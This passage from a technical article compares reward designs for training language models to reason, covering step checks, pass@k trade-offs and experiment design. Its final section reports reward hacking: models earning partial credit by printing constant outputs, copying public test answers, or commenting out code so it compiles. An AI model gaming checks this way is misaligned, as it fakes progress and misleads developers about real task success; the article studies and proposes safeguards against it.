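The base part gives 0.60 for the right answer and up to 0.25 for format and parsing. The process part rewards new deductions and steps that agree with the final answer, and it penalises contradictions. It applies only if the model's formal version of the clues has a solution, and a wrong answer halves it. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with perfect reasoning scores 0.60, while a correct, well-formatted answer with no process credit scores 0.85. Like *ExecVerify*, this system checks individual steps but gives the whole rollout one score.

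Ali and colleagues trained four models of 1.7 to about 14 billion parameters with groups of eight rollouts, and averaged three runs. They compared the full reward with a version without the novelty term and with outcome-only training in the same output format. These are the shares of ZebraLogic puzzles solved completely:

| Model | Outcome only | Without novelty | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.00% | 19.28% | 54.00% |
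| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.14% | 61.42% | 73.71% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.00% | 53.71% | 55.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.85% | 69.42% | 77.85% |

Without the novelty term, three of the four models did worse than with outcome-only training, even though the reward still penalised contradictions. Two of the four did worse on AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission questions, while all four did better on Knights and Knaves puzzles, where some speakers always lie. The full reward beat outcome-only training in all twelve comparisons, by 5 to 18 points. Among these systems, this is the clearest evidence that checking steps can improve final answers, and it also shows that the improvement depends on which check is used.

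The novelty term also kept the reasoning short. On puzzles it failed to solve, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 9 steps with the full reward and 49 without the novelty term, and its contradictions rose from 0.46 to 6.77 per 100 steps. Removing the contradiction penalty as well raised accuracy from 61.42% to 66.14%. Ali and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged bad steps but gave no information about which steps to take.

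Novelty is a good measure of progress in these puzzles because there are only finitely many arrangements, and each new fact rules some out. In mathematics, a model could derive new, true statements forever without getting closer to the answer. The solver relies on the model's own translation of the clues, so a mistranslation can let wrong reasoning pass. The 4-billion-parameter model's most common type of failure on ZebraLogic was a wrong answer that passed the solver's check.

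### Learned judges and an outcome gate

Most free-form reasoning has no solver to check it, but a process reward model can score any step written in ordinary language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this model as a network that estimates the probability that step $z_t$ is correct, given the problem and the steps so far, with the logarithm of that probability as the step's reward. It can also learn to reward useful steps as well as valid ones. But its score is only an estimate, and the textbook warns that the language model may learn to write steps that look plausible instead of steps that are right. By contrast, a deduction that Z3 accepts does follow from the formal clues, however the language model phrased it.

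Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH with the product of a process reward model's step scores as the only reward. The model scored 31.16% on GSM8K, compared with 71.11% after ordinary GRPO. During training on hard problems, the process reward rose quickly while the share of correct answers barely changed. A second process reward model, not used in training, gave the resulting solutions very low scores. The same reward did almost no harm to a 7-billion-parameter model, so the damage depends on the model being trained.

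Their solution is a gate. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses the outcome reward alone. If every answer is wrong, so that equal rewards would give no gradient, the process reward model takes over. Before training, the smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems, so the gate opens often. Each step then gets the sum of its own score and all later scores in the rollout,

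$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \geq j} r_{i,k},$$

and the advantage of its tokens is $c_{i,j}$ minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. A step that looks good but leads to poor ones gets less credit than a step that leads to good ones. *VeriGate* therefore deals with the difference between validity and progress in two ways: the final answer overrules the step scores whenever it can, and each step's credit depends on what follows it.

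Averaging the smaller model's accuracy over the six benchmarks in the study gives:

| Reward | Step-level credit | Gate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | No | – | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores | No | No | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores | No | Yes | 26.7% |
| Separate step scores, without later steps | Yes | Yes | 25.3% |
| Separate step scores, with later steps | Yes | No | 21.7% |
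| Full *VeriGate* | Yes | Yes | 27.8% |

The gate matters more than the step-level credit. With the gate, scoring the whole response once gave 1.9 of the 3.0 points by which *VeriGate* beat GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues describe the gain as about 20%, but that figure is the average of the relative increases on each benchmark. Most of the 3.0 points came from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.10% to 27.71%. For the larger model, the average gain was 1.6 points.

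Adding later steps' scores to each step's own can favour early steps over equally good late ones. If every step in a four-step solution scores 0.5, the sums are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the early steps get positive advantages and the late steps get negative ones. Longer solutions also get larger sums. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums for a problem leaves the advantages unchanged, but extra plausible steps change some sums more than others, so the proof doesn't rule out padding. *DeepSeekMath* normalises the step scores before adding them, which removes the bias when all steps score the same.

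A program checker could use the same gate without a learned model. In Countdown, it would score groups that contain a correct program on the outcome alone, and give partial credit for parsing, running and using legal numbers only when every program in the group is wrong. Partial credit would then never narrow the gap between a correct program and a near miss in the same group. For legal programs in all-wrong groups, the reachability search could replace those partial scores and identify the line at fault.

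## Training against a free-form baseline and reading the result

To find out whether such a reward produces a better model, a developer has to train a second model on free-form reasoning, with equal care, and compare the two. One small experiment did this with the Countdown checker and its five weighted checks. The model that wrote programs was right more often than the free-form model on the first try, but it solved fewer problems when both had sixteen tries.

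### How the two runs worked

The experimenters used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, on problems with three or four numbers. For the warm start, they fine-tuned the model for one epoch on worked solutions, each with free-form reasoning followed by a final expression. The loss fell from about 6 to below 1 within a few steps and then levelled off.

Reinforcement learning then ran for 100 iterations. In each iteration, the model wrote 16 rollouts per problem for 128 problems, or 2,048 in all, and the leave-one-out advantages determined the update. The free-form reward was 1 for a legal expression that hit the target and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. Two additional terms, each with a coefficient of 0.001, penalised drift from the fine-tuned model and encouraged varied output.

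Fast inference software wrote the rollouts, while a separate library calculated the gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same text, especially once an update has changed the model. To correct for this, the experimenters multiplied each rollout's term in the gradient by

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},\; e^2\right),$$

where π is the probability under the model in training and μ the probability under the sampler. Both must cover only the tokens of the response. If padding tokens slip in, they dominate the ratio and the correction becomes meaningless. In the free-form run the average weight stayed between 0.58 and 1.33, far below the cap of about 7.4.

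The program run used these same settings. Its prompt required a program and ruled out free-form reasoning, and its reward came from the five checks. The starting model was also the same. It had been fine-tuned only on free-form solutions, so it had to learn the program format during reinforcement learning.

The experimenters trained each model once and tested it on 50 problems, with 16 samples per problem:

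| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.338 | – | 0.800 |
| Free-form, reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.665 | 0.780 |
| Programs, reinforcement learning | 0.613 | 0.663 | 0.720 |

With one try, reinforcement learning with free-form answers scored 21 points higher than SFT alone, and reinforcement learning with programs scored another 6 points higher. With two tries, programs and free-form answers scored the same. With 16 tries, the ranking reversed, and the model trained only with SFT came first.

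Average rewards can't replace these accuracies in the comparison, because wrong answers earn different amounts. Programs averaged 0.79 on the test problems and free-form rollouts averaged 0.61 at the end of training, but a legal program with the wrong answer gets 0.50, while a wrong free-form answer gets at most 0.1. The accuracies are comparable only if the free-form scorer, like the program checker, required answers to use every number. The task statement is looser, so the free-form test would have been easier if the scorer followed it.

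### Why more tries reverse the ranking

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose training raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 on one problem and lowers it from 0.1 to 0 on another. Average pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.45, but average pass@16 falls from 0.91 to 0.50, because the model already solved the first problem almost every time within 16 tries and can no longer solve the second.

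The Countdown results suggest a shift of this kind. For a single problem, pass@2 minus pass@1 is

$$1-(1-p)^2-p = p(1-p),$$

which is largest when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. The average was 0.114 for the free-form model and 0.050 for the program model. Doubling these figures gives the chance that exactly one of two answers to the same problem is right, which was 23% for free-form answers and 10% for programs. The program model tended to solve a problem nearly every time or hardly ever, so a second try seldom helped.

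The experimenters' explanation is that partial credit for valid, legal programs concentrates the model on a few templates. The program format alone could have the same effect. Given the numbers 74, 5, 20 and 88 and the target 50, the free-form model tried several dead ends before it found (88 − 74) × 5 − 20, and different samples can explore different dead ends. The program model usually wrote a single line, which left no room to try anything else.

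Outcome rewards alone can also reverse the ranking. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* summarises experiments by Yue and colleagues in which the base model overtook the trained model on pass@k as *k* grew. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which reinforcement learning raised first-try accuracy by about two points but lowered pass@64 by about three. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), GRPO made even the correct answers of a Qwen2.5 model more alike. Three measures of diversity fell on all six mathematics benchmarks, by 35% to 50% on GSM8K.

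Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain this by asking how much a small rise in *p* is worth:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

The derivative of pass@1 with respect to *p*, the probability that a single sample is correct, is always 1. The derivative of pass@16 is 3.3 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.0005 when *p* is 0.5. Training on a problem the model solves half the time therefore barely raises pass@16, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model writes.

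As a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH for 20 epochs, the share of training problems it solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping at epoch 5 would have given nearly the same pass@1 and a higher pass@256.

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@k falls. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above its starting value on the hard benchmarks.

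That result is encouraging for decomposed rewards, which also provide a signal on such problems, although in Countdown that signal is mostly about legality.

The ranking doesn't always reverse within 16 tries. In *Structured Q&A Reasoning for Language Models*, Jamwal and Bhat (2026) trained the same half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in a question-and-answer format. Reinforcement learning with no judge reward raised pass@1 from 35.5% to 41.5% and pass@16 from 75.2% to 77.0%. On Countdown, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the fine-tuned model had caught up by 16 tries. Output variety fell much less on GSM8K than on Countdown.

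### One answer or many

Pass@1 is the right comparison for users who need a single answer and can't check it, and the program model leads on that measure. If users can check answers, they can keep sampling until one passes, so pass@k measures how often they get a correct answer within k tries. Countdown users can always check their answers, because the checker needs only the numbers and the target. With 16 tries per problem, the fine-tuned model would serve them at least as well as either model trained further.

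However, the same number of tries may not use the same number of tokens. If a free-form answer takes five times as many tokens as a program, five programs use as many tokens as one free-form answer. Their pass@5 is between 0.663 and 0.720, compared with 0.551 for the single free-form answer. Programs could therefore be the better choice for a fixed number of tokens, even where their pass@k is lower for the same k. To find out, a developer has to record the average output length in both runs.

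Users who can sample many answers but can't check them have to choose one another way, such as by majority vote. Pass@k overstates the accuracy they will get, because the right answer may be among the samples but lose the vote.

### Did the format or the reward cause the gain?

The program run changed the prompt, the format and the reward at the same time, and the experimenters did not use an outcome reward to train a model to write programs.

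Jamwal and Bhat provide a partial substitute. Their model alternates between generating a question and answering it, with each part in its own tags. They had a larger model rewrite existing solutions in this format, fine-tuned their model on the rewritten solutions, and then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning with leave-one-out advantages. In some runs, a language model also rated the relevance and quality of each question-and-answer pair, but the rating had too little weight for a wrong answer to outscore a right one.

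| Training | Countdown pass@1 |
|---|---|
| SFT, free-form | 28.8% |
| SFT, questions and answers | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, free-form | 48.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, questions and answers, no judge | 59.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, questions and answers, with judge | 60.1% to 62.3% |

The new format added 11.3 points without the judge. Adding the judge gained another 0.2 to 2.4 points, but the gain did not rise steadily with the judge's weight. On GSM8K, the score was 41.5% without a judge, 40.8% with the smallest judge weight, and 42.6% with the largest.

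If programs behaved the same way, an outcome reward alone might produce the whole 6-point gain. The analogy is loose, because a question-and-answer chain is still prose and leaves room for search. The "no judge" reward also included 0.1 for a valid format and small penalties for structural errors and excess length. The larger model's rewriting may have helped too, although the two fine-tuned models were less than two points apart before reinforcement learning.

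An older study comes closer to the missing comparison, on different problems. Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *REFT*, trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, once with free-form reasoning and once with Python. Each version had SFT first and then PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains an extra network to estimate the baseline. The reward was 1 for the right answer, with 0.1 for a wrong number where answers were numeric. The averages over the three sets were:

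| Model | Free-form, SFT | Free-form, RL | Python, SFT | Python, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | 51.75% | 55.89% | 64.51% | 71.16% |
| CodeLLAMA | 52.56% | 59.31% | 67.96% | 75.43% |

After reinforcement learning without a decomposed reward, the Python versions scored 15 to 16 points higher than the free-form versions, and most of that lead already existed after SFT. The gain from reinforcement learning was larger for Python than for free-form, by 2.5 points with Galactica and 0.7 with CodeLLAMA. This small difference is hard to interpret because the KL penalty was five times as strong in the free-form runs.

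Python's advantage over free-form reasoning may not carry over to Countdown. On a word problem, the interpreter does the arithmetic that a free-form model must do itself. In Countdown, both formats end in an expression that the checker evaluates, and the model must work out the values beforehand to choose the right operations, so writing a program saves it little work.

Luong and colleagues also tested removing only the 0.1 credit. CodeLLAMA's accuracy on GSM8K with Python fell from 75.28% to 74.40%, a difference of about 12 of the 1,319 problems. This difference is too small to establish a benefit from one run.

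Their results with many samples fit the Countdown pattern. With one Python answer per GSM8K problem, reinforcement learning put CodeLLAMA 11.6 points ahead of SFT. With 100 answers per problem, the lead shrank to 4.2 points when a separate reward model chose the best one, but was still 10.0 points with a majority vote. Sampling more answers makes up for the lack of reinforcement learning only if the user has a good way to choose among them.

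The same study also shows how programs can make an outcome reward more reliable. One multiple-choice question asks for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 centimetres. The correct answer is 198 square centimetres. The free-form model calculated 172 but chose 198, so it would have received full reward. On the multiple-choice set, reinforcement learning raised Galactica's Python accuracy by 5.9 points but its free-form accuracy by less than 0.1. On a version with numeric answers, free-form accuracy rose by 5.2 points.

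In *CC-LEARN*, Ye, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards within a single program format. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer general-knowledge questions with short Python programs that query a second model for single facts. Each program had to work on six questions built from the same template. One reward gave 0.2 for every right answer, while a coarser one gave this credit only if at least four of the six were right. Both also included the same terms for how the program used the second model.

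Training with the coarser reward gave higher scores in eight of ten comparisons, but by at most 1.2 points, and never gave a score more than 2 points lower. Each score has an error margin of about 2 to 4 points, so these results are no evidence that the model learned more from the finer reward. Training with either reward beat SFT by about 10 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, when a program counted as correct if it answered at least four of its six questions. The SFT model had only 500 example programs to learn from, while reinforcement learning used 5,000 questions and their variants. No run used free-form reasoning, so the effect of the format remains unknown.

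Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, compare code with free-form reinforcement learning on a larger scale. They gave four ordinary chat models a Python interpreter, up to ten turns to use it, and two worked examples selected from the models' own attempts. Their method, CodeAdapt, changes no weights. They compared each chat model with a reasoning model from the same family that had been trained by reinforcement learning to write long free-form chains of thought.

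On a hard version of Countdown that uses all the numbers from 1 to 10, the code-using models averaged 89.5% and the reasoning models 81.6%. On AIME, the reasoning models scored higher, with 71.8% against 48.8%. Across all eight tasks, the code-using models used 10% to 81% fewer output tokens.

Without the worked examples, access to Python lowered the average Countdown score from 39.7% to 31.3%. But the examples alone don't explain the benefit of code, since DeepSeek V3 scored 50.5% with free-form examples and 71.6% with code. Full Python also lets a model write a loop that searches through expressions and then read the result, which the arithmetic subset doesn't allow. These results support giving a model an interpreter while it works, but they provide little evidence about using a checker's score as a reward.

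### Could six points be chance?

The two Countdown experiments give a rough idea of the uncertainty. Both trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on free-form answers for 100 steps with leave-one-out advantages and tested it on 50 problems, but one reached 55.1% and the other 48.6%. The 6.5-point gap between these baselines is larger than the 6.2-point gain from programs. However, the settings differed, including the number of rollouts per problem, and the fine-tuned models were already 5 points apart before reinforcement learning began.

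A baseline from another study is therefore a poor comparison. *What Broke & Why* says the trained model and its baseline must be tested with the same script. In one of its examples, a trained 14-billion-parameter model beat its baseline by 16.7 points when it always chose the most likely token, but lost by 23.6 points with its thinking mode switched on.

Even with identical scripts, 50 problems is a small sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models problem by problem, because both tend to do worse on the same problems. For each problem, the difference is the share of the program model's 16 answers that are right minus the same share for the free-form model. If these differences have standard deviation *s*, the standard error of their average over *N* problems is $s/\sqrt{N}$.

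If *s* is 0.3, which is an assumption, 50 problems give a standard error of 0.042. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −2 to +14.5 points, so the data are compatible with no gain at all. To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs

$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

problems. For a difference of 6 points this comes to about 196. With 50 problems, the smallest difference that the test would reliably detect is about 12 points.

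The published scores allow a rough check on the assumption. Because pass@2 is the average of $2p - p^2$, the variance of *p* across problems is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = 2\,\text{pass@1} - \text{pass@2} - (\text{pass@1})^2.$$

After allowing for the noise from using 16 samples, the scores on individual problems have a standard deviation of about 0.44 for programs and 0.37 for free-form answers. The standard deviation of their difference, *s*, is 0.3 only if the two models' scores correlate at about 0.74. If the correlation is 0.5, *s* is 0.41 and the test needs about 365 problems. Anyone with the original outputs could calculate *s* directly.

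More samples per problem would hardly help, since sampling noise makes up at most about 5% of the variance in either model's scores and the rest comes from the choice of problems. A developer also shouldn't lower the sampling temperature to reduce the noise. Miller warns that this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance between problems.

The fall in pass@16 is even weaker evidence. With 16 samples per problem, pass@16 is the share of problems with at least one right answer. The fine-tuned model solved 40 of the 50, the free-form model 39 and the program model 36. Even if the program model lost three problems to the free-form model and gained none, three fair coin flips would all land the same way a quarter of the time. The main reason to expect a loss of coverage comes from the larger studies of reinforcement learning.

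Larger tests can change a result considerably. In *What Broke & Why*, a model scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. Countdown problems are trivial to generate, and testing a model on 1,000 of them with 16 samples each takes about as many rollouts as eight of the 100 training iterations. The Python library *evalci* (2026) estimates how many test items a comparison needs and can allow for problems that are hard for both models.

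A larger test set does nothing about variation between training runs. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds end with different models, and published estimates of the spread vary widely:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write code, and less than 0.5 for one with 32 billion.
- *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents try to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, found mostly 1 to 3 points, but as many as 6.9 on code.
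- In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or the training recipe. One extra run overturned five conclusions that were already in the draft.

If each method has *S* training runs and the standard deviation between seeds is $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

$$\frac{s^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}.$$

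With 1,000 test problems and *s* at 0.3, detecting a 6-point difference takes 3 runs per method if scores vary by 2 points across seeds, and 14 if they vary by 5. The Countdown experiment had one run per method, so its variation across seeds is unknown. Three runs per method are a sensible start because they give a first estimate of that variation and show whether more runs are needed.

### A two-by-two experiment

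Separating the effects of the format and the reward requires four kinds of training run. The existing results cover two of these, one only approximately, because the free-form reward included 0.1 for format.

| | Outcome reward | Decomposed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 0.551 | Missing |
| Program | Missing | 0.613 |

Write *F* and *P* for the accuracy of the two formats, with a subscript for the reward. The published gain is the sum of two effects:

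$$P_{\text{dec}} - F_{\text{out}} = (P_{\text{out}} - F_{\text{out}}) + (P_{\text{dec}} - P_{\text{out}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the format under an outcome reward, and the second is the effect of the decomposed reward on programs. The fourth cell, $F_{\text{dec}}$, shows whether partial credit helps programs more than it helps free-form reasoning. This cell is easy to fill for Countdown because a free-form answer ends in an expression that the same checker can parse, evaluate and test for legal numbers.

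A fair version of the experiment could run as follows:

1. **Give each format its own warm start.** Use the same solved problems for both, and convert each final expression into a program by machine, so that neither format gets better solutions to imitate. Each fine-tuned model then serves as the reference for its own KL penalty. Otherwise the penalty pulls the program model back towards free-form text.
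2. **Tune every cell equally.** Keep the problems, rollouts and number of iterations the same, but allow each cell the same number of trial runs to choose a learning rate. Partial credit shrinks some leave-one-out updates, so a learning rate that suits one reward may not suit the other.
3. **Match the tokens.** Set the same maximum length and record how many tokens each model writes. Compare the models after equal numbers of rollouts and again after equal numbers of generated tokens, since the shorter format gets more rollouts for the same budget.
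4. **Score all four cells with one function.** It should evaluate the final expression under a single rule about unused numbers, at a single sampling temperature.
5. **Choose the measures in advance.** Report pass@1 and pass@16 on at least 1,000 new problems, with several seeds, and decide beforehand which of the two will settle the question.

Each format still needs its own prompt, so the measured effect of format includes the effect of the prompt. Training with a few different wordings of each prompt would show how much the wording matters. A further run in which the model reasons freely before writing a program would test whether programs lose coverage because they leave the model no room to search.

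The experiment also needs more seeds for some questions than for others. If $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the same in every cell, seed variation adds $2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/S$ to the variance of a comparison between two cells. This term falls to $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/S$ when the format effect is averaged over both rewards. It rises to $4\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/S$ for an estimate of whether partial credit helps one format more than the other, because that estimate is a difference between two differences.

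The most informative result would be $P_{\text{out}}$. If programs with an outcome reward also reach about 0.61, the format or its prompt explains the gain, and the partial credit is unnecessary. If they stay near 0.55, the decomposed reward explains the gain. The model might also fail to learn at all if it writes too few valid programs at the start. In that case, the developer should try a warm start on programs before concluding that training needs partial credit.

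## How partial credit is gamed and how to detect it

If a wrong answer earns partial credit and is easy to produce, a model can raise its average reward without solving more problems. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, watched this happen when they trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to solve competitive programming problems in the language Lua. Their usual reward was 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 for anything else. In two extra runs, a program also earned 0.2 if it finished without an error but printed the wrong output. These are the resulting pass@1 scores, counting only programs that passed every test:

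| Reward | Codeforces test split | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 24.76% | 23.00% |
| Partial credit, run 1 | 13.33% | 18.57% |
| Partial credit, run 2 | 15.62% | 20.16% |

On the Codeforces test problems, which come from the same source as the training problems, partial credit lowered the model's score by 9 to 11 points. That is only 10 to 12 of the split's 105 problems, but the training records support the same conclusion. Average partial credit rose faster than average full reward, and the model often described its answer as a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed a fixed string like "0". Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing only the public tests, and models learned to copy those tests' expected outputs into their programs.

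The LiveCodeBench scores are weaker evidence. Two other all-or-nothing runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.87% and 21.58%, so one partial-credit run did better than one all-or-nothing run.

A similar problem arises when an intermediate check is the entire reward. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to repair code that no longer compiled. A patch can make code compile without fixing it, for instance by commenting out the faulty line. When every patch that compiled received a reward of 1, the compile rate rose sharply early in training and then fell back. The share of patches that compiled and did the same job as the developer's fix stayed flat or fell slightly.

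### When a safe wrong answer pays

Suppose a model can write either a real attempt at a problem or a safe program that is almost certainly wrong. The safe program scores *s*. The attempt succeeds with probability *p* and scores *v* if it does, and otherwise scores *f* on average. The attempt has the higher expected reward if $pv + (1-p)f > s$, which means

$$p > \frac{s-f}{v-f}.$$

In Countdown, a safe program that adds up all the given numbers always runs and is always legal, so it scores 0.50 even when it misses the target. A real attempt that fails with a runtime error scores 0.15. If all failed attempts end this way, a real attempt has a higher expected score only if its probability of success, *p*, is above 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41. A model that solves 30% of its problems and crashes on the rest averages 0.405. It could raise its average to 0.50 by always adding up the numbers, even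 though it would then solve almost nothing.

In the Lua experiment, an honest attempt had three possible outcomes. If it passes with probability *p* and crashes with probability *c*, its expected reward is

$$p + 0.2\,(1-p-c),$$

which is more than the 0.2 for printing "0" only if *p* is greater than *c*/4. On a problem that the model solves once in 50 tries, a crash rate above 8% is enough to make the constant pay better. The constant is probably also easier to learn, because the same program works on every problem, while a real solution works on only one.

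The formula applies to the other reward ladders as well. This table gives the success rate that an attempt needs if all its failures crash or don't compile:

| Reward | Safe wrong answer | Crash or failed compile | Correct | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1 | 41% |
| Lua programs (Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues) | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| Secure code (Sijwali and Saha) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 50% |
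| SQL (Kulkarni and Srikumar) | 1 | −100 | 1,101 | 8% |
| Performance code (Jing and colleagues) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 to 1.26 | 50% to 4% |

The incentive is weaker for a model that rarely crashes. Going by the average reward and accuracy in the Countdown run, the model's wrong programs scored about 0.46 on average. With that value for *f*, the threshold falls from 41% to about 7%, so the safe program would earn a higher average reward only on problems the model almost never solves. The trained model failed all 16 tries on 14 of the 50 test problems, and those are the outputs to inspect for safe programs. The scores alone can't distinguish a real attempt that narrowly misses from a program that just adds up the numbers, since both get 0.50.

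These thresholds compare expected rewards, which leave-one-out training increases directly. GRPO can make the problem worse because it rescales rewards within each group. In a group of 32, the size used in the Lua experiment, if 16 programs print "0" and 16 crash, the first 16 get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, whether the partial credit is 0.2 or 0.02.

### Making every correct answer outscore every wrong one

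One safeguard is to keep partial credit small enough that no wrong answer can outscore a correct one. Jamwal and Bhat derive such a limit in *Structured Q&A Reasoning for Language Models*, where the reward includes the language-model judge's average rating, between −1 and 1, multiplied by a weight λ.

A correct answer earns 1, plus 0.1 for a valid format, and penalties for length and structure can take away up to 0.2. The worst correct answer therefore scores 0.9 before the judge's rating, and 0.9 − λ if the judge gives it the lowest rating. The best wrong answer earns 0.1 for its format and λ from the judge. Every correct answer outscores every wrong one if

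$$0.9 - \lambda > 0.1 + \lambda,$$

so λ must be below 0.4. Jamwal and Bhat tried weights up to 0.35 and saw no reward gaming. They trained one small model with one seed and tried no weight above the limit, so the experiment doesn't show that the rule was what prevented it.

The rule compares finished answers, but training changes how likely the model is to produce each kind of answer, so the probabilities matter too. The Countdown weights easily satisfy the rule, since a correct program earns 1 and a wrong one earns at most 0.50. Yet the safe program has a higher expected reward than an attempt that succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise crashes.

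The same can happen in the question-and-answer system with a weight of 0.35. In the worst case, the judge gives its top rating to a polished wrong answer and its lowest rating to every honest attempt. The polished wrong answer then scores 0.45. Without other penalties, an honest attempt scores 0.75 if right and −0.25 if wrong, so its expected score is higher only if it has more than a 70% chance of being right. Such a bad judge is unlikely, but the rule doesn't exclude it.

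The formula implies a stricter design rule. A developer chooses the lowest success rate at which the model should still attempt a problem and keeps $(s-f)/(v-f)$ below that rate. For Countdown problems that the model solves 5% of the time, the reward gap between a safe program and a crash would have to shrink from 0.35 to about 0.04.

### Reducing the incentive

The simplest remedy is to give less partial credit. Dividing all the partial scores in Countdown by ten lowers the threshold from 41% to under 4%. In the Lua experiment, reducing the credit from 0.2 to 0.02 would make an honest attempt worthwhile whenever *p* exceeds *c*/49. Smaller partial credit works with leave-one-out advantages, but it has almost no effect under GRPO in groups where every program is wrong.

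The argument for fading out partial credit during training is that it helps most while the model is still learning to write programs that run. Fading has the same limitation under GRPO, where even a tiny credit can produce full-sized advantages, so the credit needs to reach zero at some point. The Lua experiment used one fixed size of credit throughout, so it doesn't show how well either remedy works.

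Negative scores can still give incomplete programs partial credit, because group-based training uses only the differences between rewards. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for C++ programs that gives a positive reward only if every required check passes, and scores incomplete programs between −1 and 0. A program that scores just below 0 is about halfway between the worst failure and full success, much like a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's training runs used other reward settings, so its results don't test this design.

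#### Checking the meaning before giving full credit

Li and colleagues replaced the compile-only reward with a three-level one: 0 for a patch that did not compile, 0.5 for one that only compiled, and 1 for one that also did the same job as the developer's fix. If a patch compiled, a language model compared it with the developer's fix. Training with this reward was stable, and accuracy rose from 38.5% to 48.0%. The full system, which also used the process scores described below, reached 53.5%.

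The second check probably helped more than the half credit did. Li and colleagues also continued one run from the same checkpoint without the middle level, rewarding only correct patches. It reached 47.5%, or two fewer correct patches out of 400 than with the middle level. Without the middle level, the compile rate fell from 87.75% to 84.25%, and the share of edits that applied successfully fell from 79.1% to 71.7%. Both runs had already trained for 239 steps with the middle level, so they don't show how an all-or-nothing reward would perform from the beginning.

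According to the formula, half credit for compiling still leaves a strong incentive to game the reward. If failed attempts at a real fix don't compile, a patch that compiles without fixing anything earns a higher reward on average whenever the success rate is below 50%. About 30% of the training rollouts did get stuck at 0.5, but accuracy improved anyway. A model may not learn to game the reward even when the formula shows that gaming would earn more.

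Li and colleagues then used partial checks without adding anything to the reward. A language model scored each step of a rollout, and the scores determined how much each step contributed to the update. Better steps got more of the encouragement when the rollout's advantage was positive, and worse steps got more of the penalty when it was negative. The weights always averaged 1 across the rollout's tokens, so steps that looked good could not improve a rollout's rank in the group. Accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, and the average number of steps fell from 23.5 to 17.0. The step scores still depend on a learned judge, but this is a good way to use partial checks without rewarding safe wrong answers.

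#### Starting with the outcome alone

Another option is to train on correctness first and add partial credit later. By then the model succeeds more often, so there are fewer problems on which a safe answer earns more reward on average than a full attempt. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used only the outcome reward for the first 50 of 500 updates, then mixed in checks of intermediate steps. The paper's comparisons don't vary this schedule, so they don't show how much it contributed.

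This is the opposite of fading partial credit out, and the choice between the two depends on how often the starting model succeeds. Before training on Fortran, Qwen3-4B wrote a correct program in only 0.09% of tries. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues sampled 128 programs per training step, so at that rate a correct one would appear about once every eight or nine steps. Training with the all-or-nothing reward still raised the model's LiveCodeBench score in Fortran from near zero to 15%.

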